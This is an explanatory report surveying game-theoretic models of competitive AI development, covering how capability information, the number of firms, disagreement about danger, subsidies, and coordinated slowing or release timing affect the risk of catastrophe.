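- Every team knows every capability. The risk is 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if μ is below *e*. Otherwise, (μ − *e*)^(*n*+1)/[*e*(*n* + 1)μ^*n*] has to be added.

The table applies these formulas to teams with *e* = 0.5.

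| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Own capability | 55.6% | 72.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| All capabilities | 41.7% | 67.2% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

In every column, safety is highest when teams don't know where they stand in the race, because a team then can't tell whether reducing its safety precautions would win the race or only make its own victory more dangerous.

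When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the risks. A weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely as teams are added, so the risk falls from 3.0% to 1.3% in the second row when μ = 5. At μ = 1, even the strongest possible team skimps on safety, and adding teams raises the risk.

When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. With *n* teams and a capability range of μ, the average gap between the best two teams is μ/(*n* + 1), which is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. Adding teams therefore always raises the risk in this case.

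Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the first case, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. AI companies now publish test scores for their models, which moves the field towards the third case, at least for released models.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that the danger of revealing capabilities depends on how decisive the race is. They keep Armstrong's scores but let luck affect who wins. Two rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart in capability, but cut safety sharply if they learn that they are close. In a very decisive race, the second effect can outweigh the first, making public information more dangerous than private information.

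In their example, publishing capabilities makes the race safer than letting each side know only its own when their measure of decisiveness is below about 6, and less safe above that. At 6, a performance lead equal to a tenth of the performance given up for total safety wins about 65% of the time. Armstrong's result is the limiting case in which luck plays no part.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might not have rushed if the true numbers had been public. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, revealed a close race and led President Eisenhower to speed up a satellite programme he had not treated as urgent.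 These cases show governments changing their pace and spending in response to information, but they provide less evidence about whether governments also gave up precautions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's safety counts. In the two-team case where nobody knows anything and μ = 1, the risk under their formula rises from 0% to 25% if the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's and luck plays no part. Part of the benefit of a team's precautions then comes when its rival wins, an outcome it values less, so the team gives up less performance for safety.

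### When a follower gambles

A follower in Armstrong's model has one chance to compete, while the two rival states in Stafford and colleagues' model can wait and learn. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and moves up by chance. In every period it decides whether to deploy the technology and how powerful a version to use. A state at the highest level can deploy safely. Below that level, a version at the limit of a state's knowledge is riskier than a less powerful one. In one example, the chance of disaster per attempt is 11% for a version at the limit and 1% for a version one level below it.

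Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the follower at level 1. To compete immediately, the follower has to accept the 11% risk. If it catches up first, it can deploy an equally powerful version at a risk of 1%. A follower willing to gamble therefore becomes safer as the gap closes, the opposite of what happens in Armstrong's model.

The follower gambles only if it badly wants to avoid losing and its basic version has a reasonable chance of winning. Otherwise it waits, and the race becomes more dangerous when the follower catches up, because both states then deploy.

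Two states tied at level 2 each have a 50% chance of losing if they wait, which lowers their expected payoff by *e*/2. Deploying a level-1 version has probability *p* of ending the race at once, in victory or disaster. It therefore avoids *p* × *e*/2 of that expected loss but adds a 1% chance of disaster, so it is worthwhile only if *e* × *p* is more than 2%. At or below that figure, the race can be completely safe, because an equilibrium exists in which neither state deploys until it can do so safely.

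A follower that takes big risks can also make the leader less careful. Stafford and colleagues find that leaders sometimes choose a riskier version themselves, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. The leader fears the follower's recklessness as well as losing. A reckless firm moderately far behind could therefore make the leader less safe, though one with no realistic chance of winning would still have little effect.

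With three states, safety depends on how far apart they are, and no simple rule about the size of the gap covers every case. A single leader with two followers is safest when enmity is low or the basic version works poorly. A three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and the basic version works well. Between these extremes, two leaders and one follower can be the safest arrangement.

### Racing for a prize with negative expected value

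Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study how the number of firms and the resources each one has affect a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes disaster less likely but delays arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of that total into speed, and the risk of disaster once AGI arrives goes up.

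In the model, reaching AGI also has a positive expected value for a firm only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level the expected value is negative, yet firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the model's three authors, explained to UChicago Harris that a firm that stays out still suffers if a rival causes a disaster, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose the firm that reaches AGI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster, which is a loss of 1 for every firm, and a 40% chance of winning a prize worth 1. Reaching AGI is then worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to the winner, so every firm would prefer that nobody reached it. But if two rivals are going to race regardless, a third firm expects −0.6 if it stays out and −0.6 + 0.4/3, or about −0.47, if it joins with an equal chance of winning.

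The third firm therefore joins unless its entry would raise the chance of disaster by more than ten percentage points. The 60% risk that exists either way does not affect its decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contains a stronger version of this result, in which the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision about when to deploy.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its capability work. Above the critical number, the effect on risk reverses. Limiting firms' computing power could therefore increase risk when only a few firms compete.

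### What one firm's promise can change

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one firm's credible promise of caution slows its rivals, all the firms can end up better off. The example with a one-month lead suggests how much such a promise could achieve, although their model is different.

Without a promise, the leader spent two months on safety and the risk was 80%. If the leader makes a binding promise to spend the full ten months, the follower can win while spending almost nine months on precautions, and the risk falls to just over 10%. The leader loses the race, but its payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.45, because losing to a fairly safe rival is better than winning with an 80% chance of disaster. If the follower makes the promise instead, the leader can also spend ten months, and the risk falls to zero.

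As in Polborn's model, the promise has to be binding. Otherwise the leader would retake the lead by cutting a few days from its ten months, and the follower would respond by cutting a few more. Armstrong and colleagues call this race to the bottom a ratchet effect.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about what one firm can do alone. In his model, three laboratories choose how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model's numbers come mostly from an illustrative scenario, and they give a 75% chance of catastrophe when the laboratories race and a 4.1% chance under a rule that binds all three. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others slow only part of the way, so the risk falls by much less. How they respond depends on the prize, and they may not reinforce the first laboratory's restraint at all.

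Some of the difference comes from how disasters happen. In Gan's model, any laboratory can cause the catastrophe, so a committed laboratory's rivals still add their own risks. In Armstrong's model, only one system can cause it, and a single promise can make that system much safer, whoever builds it.

### Why more firms raise the risk in some models and lower it in others

In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more competitors generally make a race more dangerous. Polborn, who also worked on the second model, found the opposite in 2025. The results differ mainly because of how much of the danger from its own haste a firm has to take into account.

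In Armstrong's model with no knowledge, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The extra danger matters to the team only if it wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a tenth of the time with ten. As the number of teams grows, each team therefore expects less harm from cutting its own safety, while the benefit stays the same.

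In Polborn's model, by contrast, firms have less reason to take risks when they have more rivals. A small lead then gains them less, but they bear the extra danger in full whether or not they win.

A new calculation can test this explanation by keeping Polborn's payoffs and formula for winning and changing only the rule for disaster. In this calculation, π = 0.1, α = 1, and risk rises in proportion to looseness.

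| Rule for disaster | Each firm's risk, 2 firms | Each firm's risk, 10 firms | Overall risk, 2 firms | Overall risk, 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 2.3% | 0.9% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Independent risks | 2.3% | 0.9% | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| Winner-only | 4.3% | 7.6% | 4.3% | 7.6% |

With the weakest-link rule, ten firms are safer than two, as Polborn found. With independent risks, each firm is as careful as before, but there are ten separate chances of disaster, and the total risk nearly doubles. With the winner-only rule, the overall risk rises because each firm becomes less careful.

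Gan finds a similar pattern. If each laboratory adds its own fixed hazard, they can become more cautious as their number grows while the total risk still rises. If the total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of laboratories, each one is responsible for a smaller share of it as more join, and races harder.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include a budget, which Polborn's basic model lacks. Polborn's firms can tighten or loosen their limits without using any resources, so splitting the industry into smaller firms doesn't change their options. When safety and speed draw on the same money and computing power, splitting a fixed total changes the combinations of safety and speed available to each firm.

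The calculation treats the firms as equals, so it leaves out the effect of the gap between leader and follower. In Armstrong's model with public capabilities, adding any number of firms with the same enmity as the others changes the leader's safety only if one of them enters ahead of the current follower. A single new firm a week behind the leader could leave the leader almost no room for safety.

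## What happens when firms disagree about the danger

The firms in Polborn's model share one estimate of the danger, but real developers often disagree about it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe.

### Three reasons for taking fewer precautions

A firm may take fewer precautions than its rivals because it cares less about a disaster, thinks one is unlikely, or thinks a little safety work is enough to prevent one.

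Caring less and expecting less danger can look the same from outside. Two firms with π = 0.1 and α = 3 settle at a 6.7% risk in Polborn's model. If one of them cared half as much about a disaster, both would settle at 12.0%. If that firm instead believed that every level of looseness was half as dangerous as it really is, both would settle at 13.3%. (Both figures are new calculations from his formula.)

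The firm that cares less knows that it is running a 12% risk, while the mistaken firm thinks its risk is still 6.7%. Better evidence could persuade the mistaken firm to tighten its limits, but the other firm would learn nothing new from it.

A firm may do little safety work either because it thinks a little is enough or because it thinks the work is hopeless. If it thinks one month of testing removes nearly all the danger, it will stop after a month. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, the benefit a firm expects from using 1% more computing power for safety is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the firm's own estimate of its risk. This benefit is about 25 times as large when *p* is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%.

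Being behind in the race also contributes to unsafe choices, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the size of the disaster has no effect on timing, so caring more about a disaster wouldn't slow a firm down.

### How the most optimistic estimate decides

Disagreement can cause harm even if every firm has good motives and nobody is racing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a hypothetical example in which twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great. The twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the risks and releases the particles, which affects the whole world.

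In their model, each of *N* agents wants to take a step only if it would do good overall. An agent's estimate of the step's value equals the true value plus a random error. If the step is harmful and each agent has an independent probability *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose five AI firms are considering a step that is in fact dangerous, such as letting a system run experiments without supervision, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one proceeds. With ten firms, this rises to 65%. If five firms face ten such steps, and all their errors are independent, the chance that at least one firm takes at least one of them is 99.5%.

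Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, an insurer that underestimates a risk can win business by quoting the lowest premium. This can happen even when the estimates are unbiased. If five errors are drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero, the largest is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high.

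The least cautious firm therefore decides for everyone, but it may be a different firm each time. A firm that misjudges one step may be the only one to see the danger in the next, so replacing the management of one lax company would help little. This argument assumes that one firm's mistake is enough to cause the harm, which isn't true under the winner-only rule.

The curse can also block a good step that needs everyone's agreement. If a beneficial pause requires all five firms to take part, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the pause fails 41% of the time.

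### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

AI firms' judgments of danger are correlated because the firms read the same research, use similar tests and hire from the same pool of people. The table shows how this changes the example with five firms. The figures for correlated errors were calculated for this report, assuming normally distributed errors.

| Probability of a mistake about a dangerous step | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
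|---|---|---|---|
| At least one firm thinks it safe | 41% | 29% | 10% |
| A majority think it safe | 0.9% | 5.5% | 10% |
| The average of their estimates is wrong | 0.2% | 4.9% | 10% |
| All five think it safe | 0.001% | 0.6% | 10% |

Correlation weakens the curse because the firms' mistakes tend to fall on the same steps. Every column has an average of 0.5 wrong firms out of five, but when errors are correlated, a firm that is wrong is less likely to have a rival that can see the mistake. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports a simulation of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. The chance that all 14 are wrong together is about 5 in 100 million if their errors are independent and 1.5% if the correlation is 0.5.

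Sharing evidence helps less when the firms' errors have a common source. If their errors are independent and they act on the average of their estimates, the chance of taking the dangerous step drops from 41% to 0.2%. If half of each firm's error comes from a test that misleads them all, averaging lowers the chance only from 29% to 4.9%.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that sharing evidence would always be enough. Disagreements often persist after everyone has seen the same facts, and sometimes publishing the evidence is itself the dangerous step. A vote among those able to act can also be skewed, because people who thought the action was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to take it. This applies to AI, since anyone who thought building frontier systems was too dangerous is probably not running a company that builds them.

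### Would a sensible firm correct for the curse?

The 41% figure assumes that each firm acts on its own estimate without considering what it could infer from the others' restraint. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that rational agents would consider this. A firm's decision to proceed makes a difference only if all the others hold back, so the firm should decide based on what it would believe if they did.

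Suppose a step is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and each firm's judgment is right 90% of the time. A firm that judges the step safe would be 90% confident on that evidence alone. If it then learned that the other four firms had all judged the step dangerous, its confidence that the step is safe should fall to 0.14%.

But if every firm reasoned this way and held back, no firm could tell from the others' restraint what they thought, and a firm would be right to trust its own judgment again. The essay resolves this with an equilibrium in which firms that think the step is safe proceed only some of the time. When wrongly proceeding and wrongly holding back are equally bad, the essay's formula gives each such firm about a 50% chance of proceeding in this five-firm example. If the step is dangerous, at least one firm then takes it 23% of the time. If it is safe, all five hold back 5% of the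 time. A majority vote would be wrong only 0.9% of the time in either case.

The essay cites research on federal auctions in which firms did well at avoiding the winner's curse. But a bidder that overpays loses its own money, while an AI firm that goes first may gain customers even if the step is bad for everyone. Firms may also misread a rival's restraint, since the rival may have held back because of cost rather than danger.

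Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions often keep the curse under control. A chemist who finds a promising molecule should usually pass it on for further testing despite signs of side effects, because many later stages exist to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme harms, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three.

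*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting alone has often turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues partly concede this, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. But they reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection is weakest for steps that could cause an irreversible disaster, because later successes can't make up for the disaster.

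### Which firm to help

If firms differ in how careful they are, it seems obvious that helping the most careful one would make everyone safer. Jensen and colleagues tested this by giving one of two competing firms cheaper computing power. In their model, each firm divides the computing power it buys between performance (*X_p*) and safety (*X_s*). Its performance *p* and its odds of avoiding a disaster *s* are

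*p* = *B* · *X_p*^β

*s* = *A* · *X_s*^α · *p*^(−θ)

*B* and *A* measure how productive the firm is at performance and at safety. The exponents β and α show how quickly performance and safety grow with computing power, and θ measures the tradeoff between them. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster unless the firm does more safety work.

Under the independent-risk rule, the firm's expected payoff is

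*u* = σ*q* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(*X_s* + *X_p*)

Here σ is the probability that no firm causes a disaster, *q* is the firm's chance of winning a prize worth 1, *d* is what the firm would lose in a disaster, and *r* is the price of computing power. Under the winner-only rule, σ in the first term becomes the firm's own chance of avoiding a disaster, and σ in the second term becomes the average of all the firms' chances of avoiding one, weighted by each firm's chance of winning.

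Cheaper computing power can make a firm safer or less safe. If a firm doubles both kinds of computing, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5, they rise by 19% when θ = 0.5 but fall by 16% when θ = 1.5.

Jensen and colleagues consider two meanings of "safety-conscious". A firm may believe that *A* is low, so that safety is hard to achieve, or it may face a high *d*. A firm that overestimates *A* overestimates how easy safety is to achieve and also underestimates the chance of disaster, so the formula for *s* can't separate these two mistakes.

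They give both firms the same true value of *A*, 10 in their illustration, but only one firm knows it, and the other thinks *A* is higher. They then compare halving the price of computing power for each firm. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the optimistic firm's overestimate is large enough, it is always safer to help the informed firm. If the overestimate is small, helping the optimistic firm can be safer. The result for large overestimates also does not hold when the firms' risks are independent.

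Differences in *d*, the amount a firm loses in a disaster, give no simple rule for which firm to help. In one example with independent risks, one firm would lose twice as much as the other, and helping the firm with less to lose is safer at every value of θ shown. In another example, where safety work is ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, helping the firm with more to lose is safer if θ is high enough.

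These results come from a computer search, not mathematical proofs. The program repeatedly sets each firm's choice to its best response to the other's last choice, until neither choice changes. Jensen and colleagues accepted a claim if it held at every combination of parameters they tested, and they describe the claims as robust observations about the model. The claims could fail at combinations they did not test.

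### Why helping the careful firm can backfire

Jensen and colleagues attribute the results for *d* to how the firms react to each other. The firm that fears disaster less is quicker to cut safety when it falls behind. Helping the careful firm puts its rival under more pressure to make such cuts, and the careful firm may not be able to make up for them. If the riskier firm gets the help instead, it can invest more in safety, while the careful firm gives up little safety to keep pace. The same reasoning probably applies to small differences in belief.

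As an invented example under the winner-only rule, suppose a careful firm has a 5% risk, a riskier firm has a 10% risk, and each wins half the time. If either firm then gets cheaper computing power, it wins 60% of the time.

- If the careful firm gets it, its risk falls to 4%, but its rival cuts corners and rises to 14%. The overall risk goes up from 7.5% to 8.0%.
- If the riskier firm gets it, its risk falls to 7%, and the careful firm's rises only to 5.5%. The overall risk goes down to 6.4%.

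Now suppose the riskier firm thinks safety is almost free and has a risk of 40%. It spends so little on safety that it has little left to cut, and it doesn't spend more when it gets extra computing power. The overall risk starts at 22.5%. Helping the careful firm lowers it to 18.4%, because the riskier firm wins less often, while helping the riskier firm raises it to 26.2%.

If the risks are independent, the less careful firm's 40% risk counts in full whichever firm wins. Helping the careful firm lowers the total risk only from 43.0% to 42.4%, and if the other firm's risk rises by one percentage point in response, the total ends up higher than before.

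Very large subsidies have a different effect. Jensen and colleagues find that if computing power becomes cheap enough for one firm alone, the risk falls towards zero, even if that firm isn't the careful one, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. This assumes that the firm gains nothing from better performance beyond winning, which is doubtful for a company that can sell a more capable product.

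### Whether a careful developer should stay at the frontier

The same question arises when a careful company decides whether to compete at all. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the case for competing, arguing that safety researchers need access to the most capable models. It says some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. If future systems turn out to be very dangerous, someone also has to be able to show it. Anthropic acknowledged that such research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, but said it put safety research ahead of public release until the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

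The case for a safer firm joining the race is strongest if only the winner can cause a disaster. Suppose two firms with risks of 2% and 10% are equally likely to win, so the overall risk is 6%. If a third firm with a 1% risk joins, each wins a third of the time and the others don't react, the overall risk falls to 4.3%. The new firm increases the overall risk only if it raises its rivals' risks by more than about 42%. If its own risk is 5%, a rise of just over 8% is enough. A firm therefore needs to be much safer than its average rival to be confident that joining reduces the risk.

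Under the other two rules, joining has no such benefit. With independent risks, the third firm raises the total risk from 11.8% to 12.7%, and under the weakest-link rule the total stays at 10%. Joining could still be worthwhile if the firm's research made its rivals safer. Gan finds that when safety research becomes more productive, competing laboratories speed up, which offsets 26–34% of the safety gain, so most of the benefit remains.

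Critics doubt that a careful firm has so little effect on its rivals, or that it will remain careful. In the published note *Anthropic*, Matuschak objects that the company's essay never discusses how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories, or the strong incentives its founders, funders and staff would have to speed up. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its unilateral safety commitment gives this objection some support. If competition makes a careful firm more like its rivals, its participation brings less benefit but still adds to the competition.

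In Gan's model, leaving the race can also help. When one of his three laboratories almost stops capability research, the other two cut the share of computing power they devote to it from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. His laboratories are identical, however, so the one that stops doesn't leave the lead to a more dangerous rival. The result therefore applies most directly to a firm that is no safer than its competitors. The model by Jensen and colleagues can't be used to test the effect of leaving, because its firms can't enter or leave the race.

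Much depends on whether the others would continue anyway. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh, who quote this exchange, show that firms can race to disaster because they distrust each other. Two firms that would both rather stop will keep going if each thinks its rival is too likely never to stop. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing also makes opponents more likely to race, so a firm that joins because it believes others won't stop may help make that belief true.

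The unilateralist's curse also applies to the decision to start a frontier company. Suppose another such company would do more harm than good, and twenty safety-minded groups are considering starting one. If each group has an independent 10% chance of misjudging this, there is an 88% chance that at least one will start a company. Its founders may sincerely believe that they are reducing the risk, but they should give some weight to the judgment of the groups that decided against it.

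## How firms choose when to slow down and when to release

In most of the models so far, a firm chooses once or can't restart after stopping. Real developers can slow down for a while, as Anthropic did in 2026, and speed up again if their rivals don't follow.

A cautious firm can slow down on condition that its rival does the same. Its threat to return to full speed may then replace the binding promise that the firm would need in Polborn's model.

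### Racing, or keeping pace with safety

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

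In their model, each firm picks a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* that is less than 1. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk grows with the firm's distance above the threshold.

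Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises. (Here α does not measure decisiveness.) Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate *r*.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of behaving. Under racing, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. Under pacing, what a firm does depends on where it stands:

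- Firms that are level with each other and with the threshold advance at speed *g*, exactly as fast as safety does. If they are below the threshold, they race up to it.
- If one firm is behind, it goes at full speed until it catches up. The leader decides when to stop and wait for it.
- Firms that are level but above the threshold pause until safety catches up, unless they are too far above it. In that case they race.

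The exception for firms far above the threshold arises because existing systems remain dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. A long pause therefore gives up growth while leaving both firms exposed to that danger.

### When slowing down pays

Suppose both firms start level with the threshold. If they keep pace with safety forever, their profits grow at rate *g*(α − β) and no disaster happens. For each unit of current profit, the future is then worth

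1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

If they race instead, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the danger keeps rising. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this danger as an effective hazard λ, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth just as much as it actually is. Racing is then worth

1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger, which means that

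λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The left-hand side is the danger the firms avoid when both slow from full speed to *g*, and the right-hand side is the profit growth each firm gives up.

One of the paper's examples has α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5 and λ = 0.9. If one unit of time is ten years, racing raises a firm's profit by 20% a year, a racing rival lowers it by 10% a year, the discount rate is 30% a year, and the effective hazard is 9% a year. If both firms slow to half speed, each gives up 5 percentage points of annual profit growth but avoids the 9% hazard, so both are better off. Pacing in this way is worth 4.0 years of current profit to each firm, compared with 3.4 for racing. Racing also carries an 80% chance of disaster within ten years, according to a new calculation from the same figures.

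The firms may still race. A firm that slows down alone gives up 10% a year of its own growth, because its rival's progress continues to hurt it. That is more than the 9% hazard, so a firm facing a rival that always races does better by racing too. Fudenberg and Koh test this with a leader that waits at the threshold until its racing rival catches up, then races as well. The leader does slightly worse this way than by racing from the start.

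The cost of slowing alone gives a second cutoff, (1 − *g*)α. Together the two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions, shown here with the example's values:

- If the effective hazard is below 5% a year, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Either firm can abandon pacing and go at full speed. It will then be in front, so it earns at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does.
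- Between 5% and 10%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone.
- Above 10%, pacing remains an equilibrium and racing does not, because a leader would gain from slowing down briefly even against a rival that always races.

At the first cutoff, therefore, joint pacing becomes both more profitable than joint racing and possible as an equilibrium, but racing can continue. Between the cutoffs, two firms with the same interests can end up safe or in grave danger, depending only on what each expects of the other.

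When safety progresses faster, firms gain less extra growth by going at full speed, so pacing is possible under a wider range of conditions and racing under a narrower one. A higher hazard and greater patience have the same effect. However, when danger rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

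Whether firms pause also depends on how far behind safety is at the start. If the hazard were 9% a year anywhere above the threshold, two level firms in the example would pause only if safety could catch up within about 15 months (another new calculation). Another assumption of the model is that both firms know exactly where the threshold is.

### Whose speed sets the risk

Only the more capable firm creates danger in this model. A laggard can go at full speed without adding risk until it catches up, and the leader has no reason to worry about how carelessly the laggard does so. Pacing even depends on the laggard hurrying, because a leader is less willing to stop if it expects a long wait for the laggard to catch up.

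A firm that never slowed down would still overtake any firm that did, and from then on it would determine the risk alone. The outcome claim is therefore true in the model when a rival will race whatever happens. A cautious leader could only delay being overtaken. When *g* = 0.5, a leader that is level with the threshold and a year of full-speed work ahead of its rival can advance at the pace of safety for two years before the rival overtakes it.

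The laggard is harmless only because the model leaves out accidents inside a trailing company and misuse of its weaker systems.

### Why hidden capabilities make restraint harder

A firm can make its own slowdown depend on its rival's only if it can see what the rival is doing. AI companies know much more about their own unreleased models than about anyone else's. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, and the rival can't see the capability during that lag.

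A firm that secretly goes at full speed while its rival keeps to a safer pace builds a lead until the rival finds out. The rival can then start racing too, but it can't undo the lead. The longer detection takes, the more tempting it is to cheat.

If the effective hazard is too low for pacing when capabilities are visible, it is also too low when they are hidden. If it is above the second cutoff, pacing is possible however long the lag is. Between the cutoffs, at least when the hazard never rises above the second one, pacing is possible only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh give a formula for the longest lag that allows pacing. Applied to the earlier example with a constant hazard, it gives about ten months for a hazard of 6% a year and six years for 9%.

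When the danger is moderate, pacing therefore requires firms to be transparent about their internal capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by hosting evaluators from METR, an outside organisation that tests AI systems. Their model probably understates the value of doing so, because it treats a system as harmless until its release, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that systems can do harm before then.

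Learning sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can't start again, Fudenberg and Koh let news of a stop arrive after a random delay. If the average delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes, as it eventually must. No such equilibrium exists if each firm immediately sees the other stop. But when a firm isn't sure that its rival will ever stop, quicker news also makes it more attractive to wait for the rival to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can therefore destroy the equilibrium in which both stop at once, which returns only when detection is faster still.

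*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts a different problem near the end of a race. Reliable monitoring reassures both sides while neither is close to deploying, but a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may rush to release an unsafe system first. The paper argues this in prose rather than deriving it from its equations. The prediction is consistent with the finding by Emery-Xu and colleagues that publishing capabilities can make a very decisive race more dangerous. Visibility seems to help less when a final sprint decides the race than when firms have time to respond to each other's moves.

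### When to release a finished system

A firm also has to decide when to release a system. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this decision with two identical firms and two periods. A firm can release its system in the first period, which reveals whether it is safe, or test it before releasing it in the second. If an unsafe system does harm, the firm pays for part of the damage and withdraws the system.

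An invented example shows how their model works. Suppose a firm that has the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe system and loses 5 from an unsafe one. The two systems are alike, so either both are safe or both are unsafe, and there is a 20% chance that they are unsafe. Releasing immediately gives an expected first-period result of 0.8 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. Waiting avoids this loss if tests catch every unsafe system.

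A firm that releases first and turns out to be safe keeps more than half the market after its rival enters. The table gives a firm's expected profit over both periods for different sizes of this first-mover advantage.

| First mover's later market share | If rival waits: release / wait | If rival releases: release / wait | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.28 / 0.40 | 0.30 / 0.32 | Both wait |
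| 70% | 0.36 / 0.40 | 0.30 / 0.24 | Both wait or both release |
| 80% | 0.44 / 0.40 | 0.30 / 0.16 | Both release |

In the bottom row, releasing early is best for each firm whatever its rival does. Both therefore release early and earn 0.30 each, although they would have earned 0.40 each if both had waited. They also run a 20% risk of causing harm that a test would have prevented.

In the middle row, a firm releases early only if it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. If the rival releases early, a firm that waits gets the smaller share. Releasing early also carries a smaller expected loss than it would if the firm did so alone, because the two firms divide the first-period market.

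With perfect tests, the benefit of releasing first is the probability that both systems are safe, multiplied by the market share gained above one half and by the weight on the second period. If this benefit exceeds the first-period loss, a firm does best to release early whatever its rival does. If the benefit is between half the loss and the whole loss, fear of missing out can lead a firm to release early.

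Similar technology makes premature release more likely. When systems are alike, a firm whose system is safe can expect to face a safe competitor later, so it has more reason to secure customers now. If the two risks in the example were independent, the chance of both systems being safe would fall from 80% to 64%. The benefit of moving first with an 80% share would fall from 0.24 to 0.19, just below the loss of 0.20, so a firm would no longer release early if its rival waited.

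Imperfect tests can have the opposite effect. Suppose the first mover keeps 60% of the market and tests catch only half of unsafe systems. If both firms wait, each expects a payoff of 0.025, because an unsafe system may slip through. A firm that releases alone expects 0.28, and a firm that waits while its rival releases expects 0.32. So one firm releases and the other watches. Since the systems are alike, the waiting firm learns from its rival's experience everything its own tests might miss.

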